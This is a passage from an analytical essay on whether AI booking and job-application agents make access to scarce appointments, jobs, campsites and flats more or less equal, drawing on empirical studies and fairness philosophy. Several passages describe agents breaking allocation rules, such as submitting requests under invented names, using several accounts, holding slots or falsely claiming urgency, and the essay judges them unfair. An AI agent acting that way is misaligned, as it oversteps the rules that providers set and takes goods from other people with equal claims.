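Once every applicant has an agent, the 20 who are well suited to the job have the same odds as the 80 who are less suitable. This helps the 80 but hurts the 20 and the employer. At the clinic, patients' odds simply returned to where they had started. Referrals give the employer better candidates than the draw does, but they leave 16 of the 20 well-suited applicants with no chance, however good their agents are.

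*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data on coding jobs from Freelancer.com to estimate how large such losses could be. Before AI writing tools spread, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. Most of the bids studied ranged from $30 to $250. The researchers fitted a model of the market to this earlier period, then simulated whom employers would hire if they saw no written proposals, only prices and workers' profiles.

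In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This was partly because more able workers tended to need higher pay, so they did worse once pay decided who was hired. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers as a group lost almost nothing, because they paid less for the less able workers they hired.

These results come from a model that assumes letters lose all their value. In the months after the real launch, Cui and colleagues found that letters were about half as informative as before. They also found no change in the total number of hires or in wages, but they consider that finding preliminary, and it doesn't rule out a change in who got the jobs.

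### What employers turn to instead

After the launch, employers on Freelancer.com relied more on workers' reputation scores, which reflect past jobs and reviews. The link between these scores and callbacks became 22% stronger. This favours established workers over newcomers, who have no reviews yet. It may not favour more able workers, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything an employer could see in a profile, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

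The writing checker in the 2021 experiment helped newcomers, while generative AI may make it harder for them to get started. Both can be true because a better-written profile helps when employers still read profiles for information, but helps less once they suspect that software wrote all of them.

An employer could also ask for evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants who can offer both a written application and evidence of this kind. If able applicants have a large enough advantage in the work trial, the trial identifies them even when anyone can write a good letter. An able newcomer with no contacts would prefer a trial to referrals, but the bus driver may not be able to get a day off for one.

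Employers can raise the standard for letters instead of abandoning them. In Vaccari's model, AI makes it easier for weaker applicants to imitate a good application, so abler applicants have to produce a much better one to stand out. They may then put more into applying than they did before AI, even though each page takes less work. A company that sells the AI can profit from improving it for weaker applicants, because the abler ones then buy more of its help. More testing can leave employers knowing less than before, because the company may respond by changing its product and prices to suit weaker applicants who want to blend in.

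### How many applications people send

The software company Ashby has counted about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021 (Axios, 2026). Consumer AI agents can't have caused most of that rise. Ashby's own report, *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026), dates the tripling to between 2021 and 2024, and its data end in March 2026, six months before Muse and dots came out. A weaker job market and one-click application buttons could also have raised the number. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, applications per hire doubled between 2021 and 2026 (Ashby, 2026).

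Daniel Chait, who runs the hiring-software company Greenhouse, told Fortune (2026) that job seekers can pay about $20 for a tool that sends applications "to as many jobs as they want". The average vacancy on Greenhouse attracts around 254 applicants. Chait says many of the applications look alike, so employers can't tell who is seriously interested.

Sending more applications may bring more interviews, but not in proportion. Huntr, which sells job-search software, found that users who sent 11 to 20 applications in the first quarter of 2026 got interviews from 9.25% of them, while users who sent 100 or more got interviews from 2.58%. The company advises people to send fewer and better applications, although at those rates 20 applications bring about 1.9 interviews and 100 bring about 2.6. The comparison may be misleading, since some people send 100 applications because employers keep turning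 them down.

If job seekers send twice as many applications for the same number of jobs, none of them gains, and anyone who keeps to the old number has half the chance she had before. The same is true of the race for appointments, but job applications also create extra work for the people who read them.

These figures don't show who uses automatic application services, or whether those people are richer or more desperate than others. The Freelancer.com data are only partial evidence on this. On that site, the letter tool went to workers who were already competing hard. Before it arrived, workers who would get access to it sent about 19 bids in each week they were active, compared with two for workers who would not. Among those with access, the people who went on to use the tool had already been bidding more than the rest.

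### When a model reads the application

Many employers are responding to the volume of applications with AI of their own. In a LinkedIn survey that HR Dive reported in January 2026, 93% of recruiters said they planned to use more AI that year. An applicant's result could then depend on how well the AI she writes with suits the AI the employer uses to read applications.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether AI models prefer CVs they wrote themselves. The researchers took 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI became common and had several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, rewrite each one. They then asked the models to judge the versions. Most models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for content quality.

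In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. If a person without AI had a 10% chance, an applicant with the matching model would have a 12% to 16% chance. Because the shortlist has a fixed length, applicants with the matching model would take some places from people who wrote their own CVs.

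This is better evidence for an access gap than for an advantage from choosing the right model. When the competing CV came from a different model, DeepSeek-V3 still favoured its own writing, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference. Employers can also reduce the bias. Telling the model to ignore who or what wrote the CV, or combining several models' votes, cut models' preference for their own writing over human writing by 17% to 63%.

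Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when all applicants use AI, but not the same model. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, they had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models run on their providers' computers, and the researchers also used those nine to score the applications. The other two are small models that anyone can run free on a laptop, and their letters ranked lowest.

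Once the evaluators could also see the CV, the best writer's advantage over the average fell from 0.45 points to a modest 0.12 on a ten-point scale. When everyone used the same model, about two of the 25 stronger candidates for a job dropped out of the top 25. In the most damaging combination Pagan and colleagues found, the stronger candidates all used the laptop version of Llama and the 25 weaker ones all used DeepSeek V3.2, and about 1.8 more of the stronger candidates dropped out.

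The researchers use the laptop models to represent applicants who can't pay. That probably makes the capability gap look wider than it is, since someone without a subscription can use a free chatbot or a free agent such as Muse instead of a small model on her own computer. The newer model also didn't always write the more successful letter. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o-mini to its successor, GPT-5-mini, when they saw only the letter, but preferred GPT-5-mini when they also saw the CV. An applicant can't know whether the employer will judge her letter alone or with her CV, or which model the employer uses.

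Both studies are laboratory tests, and no real employer hired or rejected anyone because of them. The candidates in Pagan and colleagues' study hadn't applied for the jobs, because the researchers matched CVs from one public collection with advertisements from another.

### Rented homes

None of these studies covers rented homes. Stories about agents that found their users a flat in Berlin, Amsterdam or New York are no substitute, because people whose agents failed are less likely to tell theirs. A proper test would compare how often similar renters with and without agents get a viewing and then a lease. Until there are such results, the effect of agents on renting can only be inferred.

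The inference depends mostly on how many replies a landlord reads. Suppose 200 equally suitable people answer an advertisement on the day it appears, and the landlord opens only the first 20 messages and picks one of the senders. A renter whose agent replies within two minutes has a 5% chance, while one who looks at the listings after work has none. If 40 renters have equally fast agents, their chances fall to 2.5% each, and the other 160 still have none. If the landlord considered everyone, each applicant would have a 0.5% chance.

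The same can happen with jobs. Chait says recruiters often get hundreds or thousands of applications within a day or two and can't keep up, and an employer who stops reading after the first fifty rewards speed whether she means to or not.

A landlord who reads every reply can look at income, payslips and references. An agent can attach the documents, but it can't raise its user's salary. Its writing could help some renters more than others. The writing checker improved spelling most for people from countries where English isn't the native language, and an agent could similarly help a newcomer to Berlin who speaks little German send a fluent message. But if all applicants send fluent messages, landlords may rely more on references from previous German landlords, which the newcomer doesn't have.

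When cities allocate affordable homes by lottery, as New York does for many of its subsidised flats, applicants gain nothing by replying first. An agent could still make sure that its user enters every draw. Agents would be less useful in Stockholm, where even the fastest one can't shorten the wait for a rented flat once its user is on the list.

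## Who has a capable agent, and who already loses out online

In July 2026, more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, and more than 50 million of them, or about one in 18, paid OpenAI for a subscription, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*.

That figure suggests how few people may get an agent that comes only with a subscription. Even if all 50 million subscribers had been on a plan and in a country with access to dots, about 94% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have been without it. The figure isn't a count of people with AI agents, since OpenAI hadn't yet released dots and many subscribers were presumably paying for a better chatbot.

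Money doesn't buy access to every model, either. OpenAI first offered its Sol model only to trusted partners and selected organisations, and Anthropic still restricted its most powerful model, Mythos, to a small number of organisations. This may matter little for booking a table, because companies design their newest models mainly for coding, research and cybersecurity. A person's country can matter more, as it did for Muse's free plan.

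### Chatbot users are not yet agent users

The most detailed recent figures on age and income are about chatbots. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 49% said they used a chatbot (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

| Group | Uses a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Lower income | 41% |
| Middle income | 49% |
| Upper income | 66% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 66% |
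| Aged 30 to 49 | 61% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 42% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% |

Men and women were about equally likely to use a chatbot at all, but 27% of men used one every day, compared with 20% of women.

Most of these people were doing something much simpler than giving an agent their login and telling it to book a table. The most common use was searching for information, which about four in ten adults did. The survey also took place about seven months before Muse came out. It is therefore better evidence of who might try an agent first than of who has one now.

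Making an agent free wouldn't automatically get everyone else to use one. Six in ten people who didn't use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason, while fewer than a third cited not knowing how as a major reason. About seven in ten nonusers thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

Even a perfect count of agent owners wouldn't show who gets scarce goods. It would include the investor whose agent failed to get him a steakhouse table and got his Resy account blocked. To measure the access gap, researchers would need to know how many people tried to book, whether they used an agent and whether they succeeded. People who fail are hard to find afterwards because they aren't at the restaurant or the campsite.

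### Connection, skill and benefit

Researchers often describe the digital divide as having three layers. The first is connection, meaning a device and good enough internet service. The second is skill in using them. The third is the benefit a person gets from them, which can differ even between two people with the same phone and skill, for instance because one of them is at work when appointments become available.

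Internet access still matters in rich countries. *Disparities in Internet Access and COVID-19 Vaccination in New York City* reports that vaccination rates were higher in areas where more households had internet access. The study didn't control for other differences between the areas, such as income, so it can't show that internet access caused the higher rates. *Changing the Narrative*, which reviews barriers to vaccination, notes that Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than white or Asian Americans to have a traditional computer or fast internet at home.

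Skill and confidence vary greatly with age. In the Pew survey, about three in ten adults under 30 were extremely or very confident using chatbots, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over. Older patients are less likely to book doctors' appointments online, according to *Investigating Patient Use and Experience of Online Appointment Booking in Primary Care*, which also cites an American study where the sharpest drop came after 65.

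An AI agent could make the first two layers matter less. Because Muse browses in the cloud, its user needs only a connection good enough to send it a message. She doesn't have to understand the booking page, although she needs the skill to give clear instructions. The third layer is harder to remove, because how much she benefits depends on what other people's agents do.

### The same river trip by lottery and by online race

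Online races favoured people from richer areas before consumer AI agents existed. The best evidence comes from permits for rafting trips on American rivers. At nine popular sites, the authorities first hold a lottery for each starting date. Permits that winners don't confirm go on sale online a few weeks later, first come, first served, on a date announced in advance. People can therefore get a trip on the same river and day either by luck or by being quick.

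Hughes (2026), in *Online Reservation Systems, Buying Frenzies and Equitable Access to Public Lands*, used this to compare the two rules. For each transaction for the 2019 and 2020 seasons, he looked up the median household income in the buyer's zip code. Incomes were about 4% higher in the zip codes of people who won the online race than in those of lottery winners. The gap was $2,856 when he compared permits for the same trip, and $3,027 when he used all the permits and adjusted for differences between trips.

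Resellers can't explain the gap, because the authorities check the permit holder's identity before the trip and there is no resale market. People were getting permits for themselves, as users of AI agents would.

On the day Dinosaur National Monument released its leftover permits in March 2020, it issued 24 permits. More than 2,000 people visited its page that day, loading it over 76,000 times. Across the rivers, every additional 10,000 page views was associated with an income gap about $1,400 wider. Some of that traffic may have come from bots or from people using several devices, but Hughes couldn't identify them.

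He thinks the most likely explanation is that the race takes poorer people more effort and gives those who take part a lower chance of success. Work schedules may play a part. The gap was about $1,000 smaller for weekend releases, and it was largest, at roughly $10,000, when the release began at 9 a.m. in the buyer's time zone. Neither result was statistically significant, so they are weak evidence at most.

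Besides the 4% difference in area income, Hughes estimated how much the trips were worth and who would get that value if every permit went by lottery or every permit went by online race. He divided the lottery's entrants into four groups by the income of their zip codes. Under the lottery, the richest and poorest groups would each get trips worth about $10.5 million a year. Under the online race, the richest group would get $12.4 million, 25% more than the poorest group's $9.9 million. On the Middle Fork of the Salmon River, however, the poorest group did considerably better than the richest.

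All these incomes are for areas rather than individuals, so a poor student in a rich zip code counts as rich. The data therefore can't show whether the people who won permits in the race were better off than those who won them in the lottery. In practice, the lottery wasn't open to everyone either. Permit holders under both rules tended to come from richer areas than Americans as a whole, since a lottery equalises chances only among those who enter it.

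### Parks and campsites

Hughes found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *Reservation Policies and Equity in National Park Access* (2025), which covers about 5.3 million reservations at seven national parks from 2021 to 2024. He measured competition by the share of permits taken in the first five minutes. In the most competitive releases, where at least three-quarters were taken that quickly, successful visitors came from zip codes with incomes 3% to 5% higher than the zip codes of people who reserved on the day of their visit.

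Glacier National Park released more day-ahead permits once the snow had cleared from its main mountain road. The share claimed in the first five minutes fell from about 90% to 70%, and the average income of the visitors' zip codes fell from about $85,000 to between $75,000 and $80,000. Demand hadn't obviously changed in those few days, so a plausible explanation is that the extra permits made speed less important.

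Early booking favours richer areas too. Yosemite changed how far ahead it released its permits, and each extra day between selling out and the visit was associated with incomes $21 to $24 higher in visitors' zip codes. At that rate, a park that sells out 180 days ahead instead of 30 would draw visitors from areas with incomes more than $3,000 higher. Releasing permits the day before the visit avoids this problem but brings back the race to book.

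The first study of this kind was about campsites, which can be in very high demand. Recreation.gov, the U.S. government's booking site, has reported nearly 19,000 people trying to reserve the same 57 sites for the same dates. *Exclusionary effects of campsite allocation through reservations in U.S. national parks* (Rice, Rushing and colleagues, 2022) examined five campgrounds where campers had to reserve some sites online and could claim others only in person. Within each campground, both kinds of site cost the same.

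The researchers bought location data for more than 3,000 mobile phones that were there overnight during the 2019 season. They estimated where each phone's owner lived from its usual evening and night-time location, then looked up that neighbourhood's median household income.

| Campground | Reserved sites | First-come sites | Difference | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckhorn | $59,735 | $53,796 | 11% | Yes |
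| Green River | $74,364 | $69,280 | 7% | Yes |
| Loft Mountain | $81,825 | $75,455 | 8% | Yes |
| Oak Ridge | $97,627 | $95,636 | 2% | No |
| Saddlehorn | $71,113 | $67,214 | 6% | No |

At Oak Ridge, near Washington, campers with reservations also came from neighbourhoods with a larger share of white residents than campers without reservations (65% compared with 58%). The other four campgrounds showed no significant difference.

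Both kinds of campsite are first come, first served, but one is booked online months ahead and the other is claimed at the campground on the day. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of booking online with the effect of planning early, as Hughes points out. The two groups may also have wanted different holidays. His comparison of identical river trips, with a lottery as the benchmark, is much better evidence that the online race itself makes a difference.

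### Vaccine appointments

The early COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, and many places allocated them through online booking. *Assessment of Digital and Community-Based Outreach Interventions to Encourage COVID-19 Vaccination Uptake* (Diaz, Chacko and colleagues, 2022) examined one large vaccination site in northern Manhattan, a racially and ethnically diverse part of New York. When the site opened in January 2021, anybody in New York State could book online. Two weeks later, the hospital limited online booking to nearby zip codes with large minority populations. Soon afterwards, it also let community groups, such as churches and centres for older people, book appointments on people's behalf.

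| How people booked | Patients | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, open to the whole state | 16,235 | 2% | 4% |
| Online, local zip codes only | 24,466 | 10% | 31% |
| Through community groups | 36,862 | 12% | 58% |

The jump from 4% to 31% is mainly the effect of people from a whole state competing for appointments in one neighbourhood. Online booking let people from far away take those appointments, much as it let learners from all over Britain take driving tests in Inverness.

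The difference between 31% and 58% is more relevant to agents, because in the second case someone else dealt with the booking system. But the community groups focused on Spanish-speaking and underserved residents, and they also answered questions and built trust in the vaccine. The study had no randomised comparison, so it can't separate the effect of booking help from the effects of targeting and outreach.

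Barcelona also offered help with online booking. *Multi-level policy responses to tackle socioeconomic inequalities in the incidence of COVID-19* (Malmusi, Pasarín and colleagues, 2022) describes 25 places where staff helped residents book a vaccination, and 19 street sites where people needed no appointment. The city put them in neighbourhoods with low vaccination coverage. Between May and November 2021, the gap between the neighbourhoods with the highest and lowest coverage shrank from 32 percentage points to 15.

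The help probably caused only a small part of that. The booking points served 1,689 people and the street sites vaccinated 2,081, in a city of about 1.7 million. Coverage would have evened out somewhat even without the help, as vaccines became plentiful.

### When the clinic offers the earlier appointment itself

Some American hospitals use a feature called Fast Pass, which offers patients earlier appointments through the hospital's online portal, so they don't have to keep checking for cancellations. Patients who accepted an offer saw a doctor an average of 15 days earlier in primary care and 24 days earlier in specialist care, according to *Patient-Centric Scheduling With the Implementation of Health Information Technology*.

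Even so, some groups benefited more than others. At the University of California, San Francisco, the system sent 60,660 offers in about nine months, and patients accepted 11% of those the researchers analysed. *An Electronic Health Record–Based Automated Self-Rescheduling Tool to Improve Patient Access* reports that patients who accepted were more likely to be white, male and native or primary speakers of English. Younger patients usually book online more, but older patients were more likely to accept these offers, perhaps because retired people can more easily come at short notice. Type of insurance made no difference.

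These patients differed in whether they accepted an offer, and some may have preferred their original date. The results suggest that some differences between groups remain even when patients don't have to watch a page, but they don't show that the portal shut anybody out.

### How agents could make access more equal

Campers, like diners, can already pay someone else to watch for openings. Rice and colleagues mention at least two services that charge for an alert when a campsite becomes available. A free agent could give the bus driver the same help. If the rafting results apply here, people already at a disadvantage in the race to book online would gain the most.

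Agents could make access more equal even if some groups have more of them than others. Suppose 100 office workers and 100 shift workers want 20 clinic appointments. At 8 a.m., 80 of the office workers and 20 of the shift workers can get to the booking page. Now suppose 66 of the office workers and 41 of the shift workers have agents, matching the shares of upper- and lower-income Americans who used chatbots in Pew's survey, and that an agent again always beats a person.

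| Situation | Appointments for office workers | Appointments for shift workers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has an agent | 16 | 4 |
| 66 office workers and 41 shift workers have the same agent | about 12 | about 8 |
| Everybody has the same agent | 10 | 10 |
| Everybody has an agent, but 15 office workers and 5 shift workers pay for a faster one | 15 | 5 |

In the second row, the shift workers as a group get about twice as many appointments as before, although fewer of them have agents. Only those with an agent gain, and a shift worker who used to book by hand on her day off now gets nothing. In the last row, the shift workers lose almost all of their gain because of the capability gap.

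An agent is less useful where the difficulty is planning ahead. Rice and colleagues cite a 1973 survey in which only 34% of Californian campers had jobs that let them plan a trip twelve weeks in advance. An agent can reserve a Yosemite permit six months early, but it can't tell a bus driver which week she will have off. It could reserve several weeks and cancel the rest later, but other visitors couldn't book those weeks in the meantime. Reservations were already going unused at Rocky Mountain National Park in 2021, when about a third of the people who had them didn't turn up.

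Agents are more promising for overcoming language barriers. An agent can read an English booking page for a patient who speaks only Spanish, explain an offer of an earlier appointment and reply before the offer expires. The community groups in Manhattan did similar work, although people may trust their church with a medical booking more than they trust Meta.

For disabled people, the argument rests on how booking works, because Hughes, Rice and colleagues, and Diaz and colleagues compared areas or ethnic groups, and none compared disabled people with others. Someone who uses a screen reader, or who types slowly because of a tremor, is at an obvious disadvantage when appointments are gone within a minute. An agent that completes the form for her removes most of that disadvantage. A deaf diner could have her agent phone a restaurant that has gone back to taking bookings by telephone. The owner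 of Bouchon Racine, who told an AI caller never to ring again, would have had no way of knowing whether it was calling for a deaf customer.

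## When a better agent is an unfair advantage

Carla and Dana book the clinic's last two appointments at 8 a.m. Carla's agent sent five requests under invented names, although the clinic allows one per patient. Dana's agent sent one request in her own name and got there first. A patient who missed out might call both results unfair, but for different reasons.

Carla broke a rule, which would be wrong even if all forty patients had the same agent, and the clinic could penalise her without changing how it takes bookings. Dana, however, followed every rule. If her success is unfair, it is because the clinic's rule rewarded her for having means that others lacked, so the complaint is mainly against the clinic.

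Unfair competition means getting a scarce good by deceiving, by breaking a legitimate allocation rule, or by defeating the equal chance that the rule's makers intended. Carla plainly competed unfairly, but Dana's case is harder. If the clinic chose 8 a.m. to give everyone the same start, a fast enough agent might defeat that purpose without breaking any written rule. Whether it does depends on what an equal chance is and who is owed one.

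### Claims, and lotteries as the second best

According to the philosopher John Broome, fairness requires people to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. A person has a claim to a good if somebody owes it to her in particular. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) illustrates this with a man who owes one person $20 and another $60 but has only $40. If he pays them $10 and $30, each gets half of what he owes them.

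If forty patients have equal claims to the clinic's ten appointments, the clinic can't divide the appointments equally, but it can give each patient a 25% chance of getting one. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that Broome considers such a lottery second-best because, although the chances are equal, only some patients get an appointment. Perfect fairness would mean giving nobody an appointment, but Broome accepts that other reasons, such as the benefit of treating ten sick people, can outweigh fairness. According to Sharadin's *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016), Broome favours a weighted lottery when claims differ in strength. A patient with twice as strong a claim would then have twice the chance.

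A fast agent doesn't give anyone a stronger claim to see a doctor. If Dana's agent raises her chance from 25% to 100%, the clinic is treating equal claims unequally, even though she has done nothing wrong.

Piller notes that ill people have a claim to see a doctor, whereas someone who needs an onion to cook dinner has a claim to one from very few people. By the same reasoning, nobody owes a diner a table at a famous steakhouse. At most, the restaurant owes her honest treatment under its announced booking rule.

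A clinic might reply that whose request arrives first was always partly a matter of luck. Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, calls this a natural lottery, because people leave a good with whoever happens to get it instead of drawing names. He argues that even a biased coin is fair if nobody knows which way it is biased. When forty people press a button at 8 a.m., nobody may have much idea who will win. Once everyone knows that the ten patients with agents will win, the race no longer works as a lottery. For Saunders, a suspicion of bias can be a reason to replace a natural lottery with a real one.

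### A race that is open to everyone

A booking page offers formal equality of opportunity when no rule keeps anyone out. The philosopher John Rawls thought this was not enough. Under what he called fair equality of opportunity, people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever social class they come from.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* explains the difference with an example from Bernard Williams. A society chooses its warriors by a test of strength that anyone may take, but only the rich eat well enough to pass it. A booking race is similar if only better-off patients have fast agents. In the encyclopedia's extension of the example, the society feeds everybody properly and teaches sword skills in every school, and wealthy families respond by paying for private lessons. The same problem could arise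 at a clinic where every patient has a free agent but some pay for a faster one.

Rawls was writing about offices and positions, so his principle applies most directly to jobs. It applies indirectly to driving tests, because some jobs require a licence, and hardly at all to restaurant bookings. The principle also allows talent and effort to affect who succeeds. Skill at instructing an AI agent may be a relevant talent in someone applying for a programming job, but it is irrelevant to whether she should see a doctor before somebody else.

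### When money replaces waiting

In *What Money Can't Buy*, Sandel (2013) objects to markets that let people pay to skip a queue. New York's Public Theater gives away tickets for Shakespeare in Central Park to people who line up. In 2010, some New Yorkers paid others up to $125 a ticket to wait in line for them. At Beijing's top hospitals, scalpers hired people to queue for appointment tickets that cost 14 yuan, about $2, and resold them for hundreds of dollars.

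Sandel objects to such markets for two reasons. They are unfair to people who can't afford to pay, and they corrupt certain goods, meaning they treat those goods as less valuable than they are. He separates the two objections with the example of lobbyists who hire people to queue for seats at hearings in Congress. If the government gave everyone vouchers for hired queuers, poorer citizens could attend too, but Sandel would still object to turning access to Congress into a product.

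Giving every patient a free agent would work like those vouchers. If the agents were equally good, this would answer much of the fairness objection. The corruption objection seems weaker here than in Beijing, because a patient whose agent books for her still pays the clinic's price and doesn't buy anyone else's place.

Michael Walzer's theory gives a different reason for concern. He argues that each kind of good should be distributed by its own principle, which depends on the good's "social meaning" in a particular society, as a review in The New York Review of Books explains. He objects when people who have much more of one good can convert it into goods that have no intrinsic connection with it, but not to their having more of the first good. He calls such conversion tyranny, in a passage the blogger merjet46 quotes in *Spheres of Justice 3* (2019). Knoll (2019), in *Michael Walzer's Republican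 Theory of Distributive Justice*, therefore reads him as defending everyone's equal freedom from domination.

On this view, a general-purpose agent could be more worrying than a reseller's bot, because the bot works on one site, while a $100 subscription to an agent might improve the subscriber's chances of getting a doctor, a flat, a driving test and a job. Harvard Gazette's *Modern life at a cost* (2012) quotes Sandel making a related point, that being rich or poor matters more when money can buy more things.

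Philosophers dispute Walzer's division between goods that money may buy and goods that it may not. Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, thinks it is a mistake to sort goods mainly by whether people may exchange them for money. If he is right, calling medicine a special kind of good isn't enough to condemn the use of a paid agent at the clinic. One also has to explain what is wrong with this use of money. On Broome's account, the problem is that it moves a patient ahead of others with equally strong claims.

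### How people ranked a queue, a lottery and an auction

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, asked 191 adults in the Vancouver area to rank the fairness of three ways a football team could sell scarce tickets to its next game. The team could auction them, draw names, or sell them to whoever came first.

| Method | Ranked most fair | Ranked least fair |
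|---|---|---|
| Queue | 68% | 7% |
| Lottery | 28% | 18% |
| Auction | 4% | 75% |

Kahneman and colleagues point out that this is the reverse of the economic ranking, which puts the auction first because the tickets go to those willing to pay most, and the queue last because waiting wastes time.

The survey's support for first come, first served may not extend to AI agents. Respondents were presumably thinking of fans standing in line, and later research suggests that the standing mattered. Franklin Shaddy and Anuj Shah ran six studies of ways to allocate scarce goods, described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Fairness in the Allocation of Scarce Goods and Services*. Participants judged a method fairer when it showed who wanted or needed the good most. They considered time the best sign of this and trusted money and personal connections less. They rated a procedure for allocating food assistance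 as less fair when they learned that some applicants had jobs during the hours when they had to apply in person.

Queues seem to have looked fair because waiting showed how much people wanted something, but an agent that polls a page all night shows almost nothing about how much its user wants an appointment. Shaddy and Shah also suggest, as a hypothesis they were still testing, that lotteries look fairest when everyone's need is about equal. If so, public opinion would be closer to Broome's view, though nobody in these studies was judging AI agents.

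### Assistants, concierges and premium cards

People who see nothing wrong with unequal agents can point out that priority has been for sale for years. An executive's assistant can ring a restaurant every ten minutes until a table comes free, and hardly anyone would call that cheating. Resy, which American Express owns, keeps some tables for the company's Platinum cardholders and moves those customers up waiting lists, according to The Week's *It's not your imagination*, which gave the card's annual fee as $695. Sandel describes "concierge" doctors who charge between $1,500 and $25,000 a year for same-day or next-day appointments. A free AI agent at least offers a bus driver some of the help that the executive already had, and banning it would protect people who can pay a human instead.

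This is a strong argument, but some of the comparisons support it better than others. The booking platform gives cardholders priority, and a concierge doctor is selling her own time. An agent is more like the assistant, because nobody has given its user priority. A critic writes, in a piece carried by the Cato Institute, that the choice between prices and queues is "really none of Sandel's business". If that means the restaurant should decide, it doesn't justify an agent that evades the restaurant's decision.

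Being allowed to use an advantage doesn't answer the complaint about unequal means, either. Sandel reports that ordinary family doctors often have 3,000 or more patients, while doctors in one concierge chain cut their lists to 600. Each doctor who makes that change leaves about 2,400 people to find care elsewhere, and those people may wait longer even though no one has broken a rule.

The comparison with the assistant changes because an agent is cheaper. If an assistant earns $30 an hour and spends ten hours watching for a cancelled table, the search costs $300, so few people will order one for an ordinary dinner. An agent can do the same search at no extra cost, so its user may use it even for a table she barely wants. In the forty-patient example, one agent barely affects anyone else, but ten can leave the other patients with no chance, even though each user did only what the first had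 done. The objection is therefore strongest while agents are cheap enough to be common but some people still lack a good one.

An old inequality may not excuse a new one. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) found that people judge a new price or wage against what they are used to, "because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just". People may accept premium cards for the same reason, in which case their acceptance is weak evidence that the cards, or agents, are fair.

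The inequality that existed before agents still matters if agents reduce it, which depends on whose tables they take. Suppose a restaurant keeps four of its 20 tables for cardholders and leaves 16 for 80 other diners, who each have a 20% chance of getting one. If 16 of those 80 get fast agents, they take all 16 tables and the other 64 get nothing. The cardholders still have their four, so the agents have helped some people without a card entirely at the expense of others without one. If the restaurant held no tables back and the main advantage belonged to people with human assistants, the same agents could take tables from those people instead.

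### Six tactics and three scarce goods

The table applies these arguments to six things an agent might do. It assumes a public clinic that allows one request per patient and has no rule about automated checking. For driving tests, it uses the British rules of 2026.

| Tactic | Dinner table | Driving test | Medical appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking once a minute | Fair if the booking site allows it | Unfair, because it breaks the ban on automated searching | No rule broken, but patients without agents have a complaint against the clinic |
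| Checking several times a second | Unfair, with little harm | Unfair, with serious harm | Unfair, with serious harm |
| Using several accounts | Unfair if it evades a limit | Unfair, and illegal if it means booking for someone else | Unfair, with serious harm |
| Holding items without buying | Fair for a few minutes, unfair if the agent keeps renewing the hold | The same, but a lost slot can cost a learner months | Unfair beyond the time needed to confirm |
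| Booking three and cancelling two | Unfair unless it cancels promptly | Impossible with one licence number, so it requires cheating | Excusable only if it cancels two as soon as the patient can choose |
| Falsely claiming urgency | Unfair, usually with little harm | Unfair wherever urgency affects the order | Unfair, with the most serious harm of all |

Higher stakes excuse a tactic less than users might hope. A patient in pain has a much better reason to want an appointment than a diner has to want a steak, but the patient she displaces may be in pain too. If their claims are equal, the higher stakes strengthen the displaced patient's complaint as much as they strengthen her excuse. If her claim is stronger, she can say so and ask for priority.

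The stakes also affect how far a provider's permission makes it fair to use a better agent. If a restaurant welcomes agents, a diner who loses a table to someone with a better one has little to complain about, because nobody owed her the table and she can eat somewhere else. A public clinic that welcomed agents would still owe all its patients an equal chance of an appointment. Driving tests fall in between, because a learner can manage without a licence for longer than a sick person can without a doctor, but she can't take the test with a different agency.

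**Checking for openings.** A person could check a page once a minute, at least for a while, but someone who can't do so at work may have a good reason to use an agent. The British ban on automated searching puts that person at a disadvantage to learners who have time to search by hand. But the ban is legitimate because it applies to everyone and protects a booking site that bots had made unstable, and a learner who ignores it gains partly because others obey it.

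Checking several times a second is different even where no rule forbids it. Suppose two diners' agents watch for the same cancelled table, each checks once a minute, and both book equally fast. Each has a 50% chance. If one switches to five checks a second, its chance rises to about 99.8%. If the other does the same, both are back at 50%, still for one table, and the site receives 300 times as many requests. Kahneman and colleagues' cardinal rule of fairness is that nobody should gain simply by imposing an equal loss on someone else, and this tactic comes close to breaking it. For a restaurant, suspending the account, as Resy did with the investor's, seems a sufficient penalty. At a clinic, the extra traffic could also stop sick people from loading the page.

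**Using several accounts.** A patient who enters the clinic's draw several times raises her own chance and lowers everyone else's, but this doesn't strengthen her claim to see the doctor. Using two accounts can be legitimate, though. If a restaurant's limit applies to each diner rather than each party, a couple can each try for a table in their own name, as two people always could.

Some sites reserve an item for a few minutes while a customer fills in the form. An agent that has to ask its user before paying needs that time. But if the agent spends hours reserving the item again each time the hold expires, it stops other people from buying something its user may never buy.

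If an appointment goes unused as a result, a doctor sits idle while patients who needed her go without. Broome's principle doesn't fully capture this problem, because every patient gets the same amount of that appointment, namely none. He would say that the clinic should satisfy patients' claims for reasons other than fairness. Wintein and Heilmann think fairness itself requires satisfying people's claims as far as possible, as well as in proportion.

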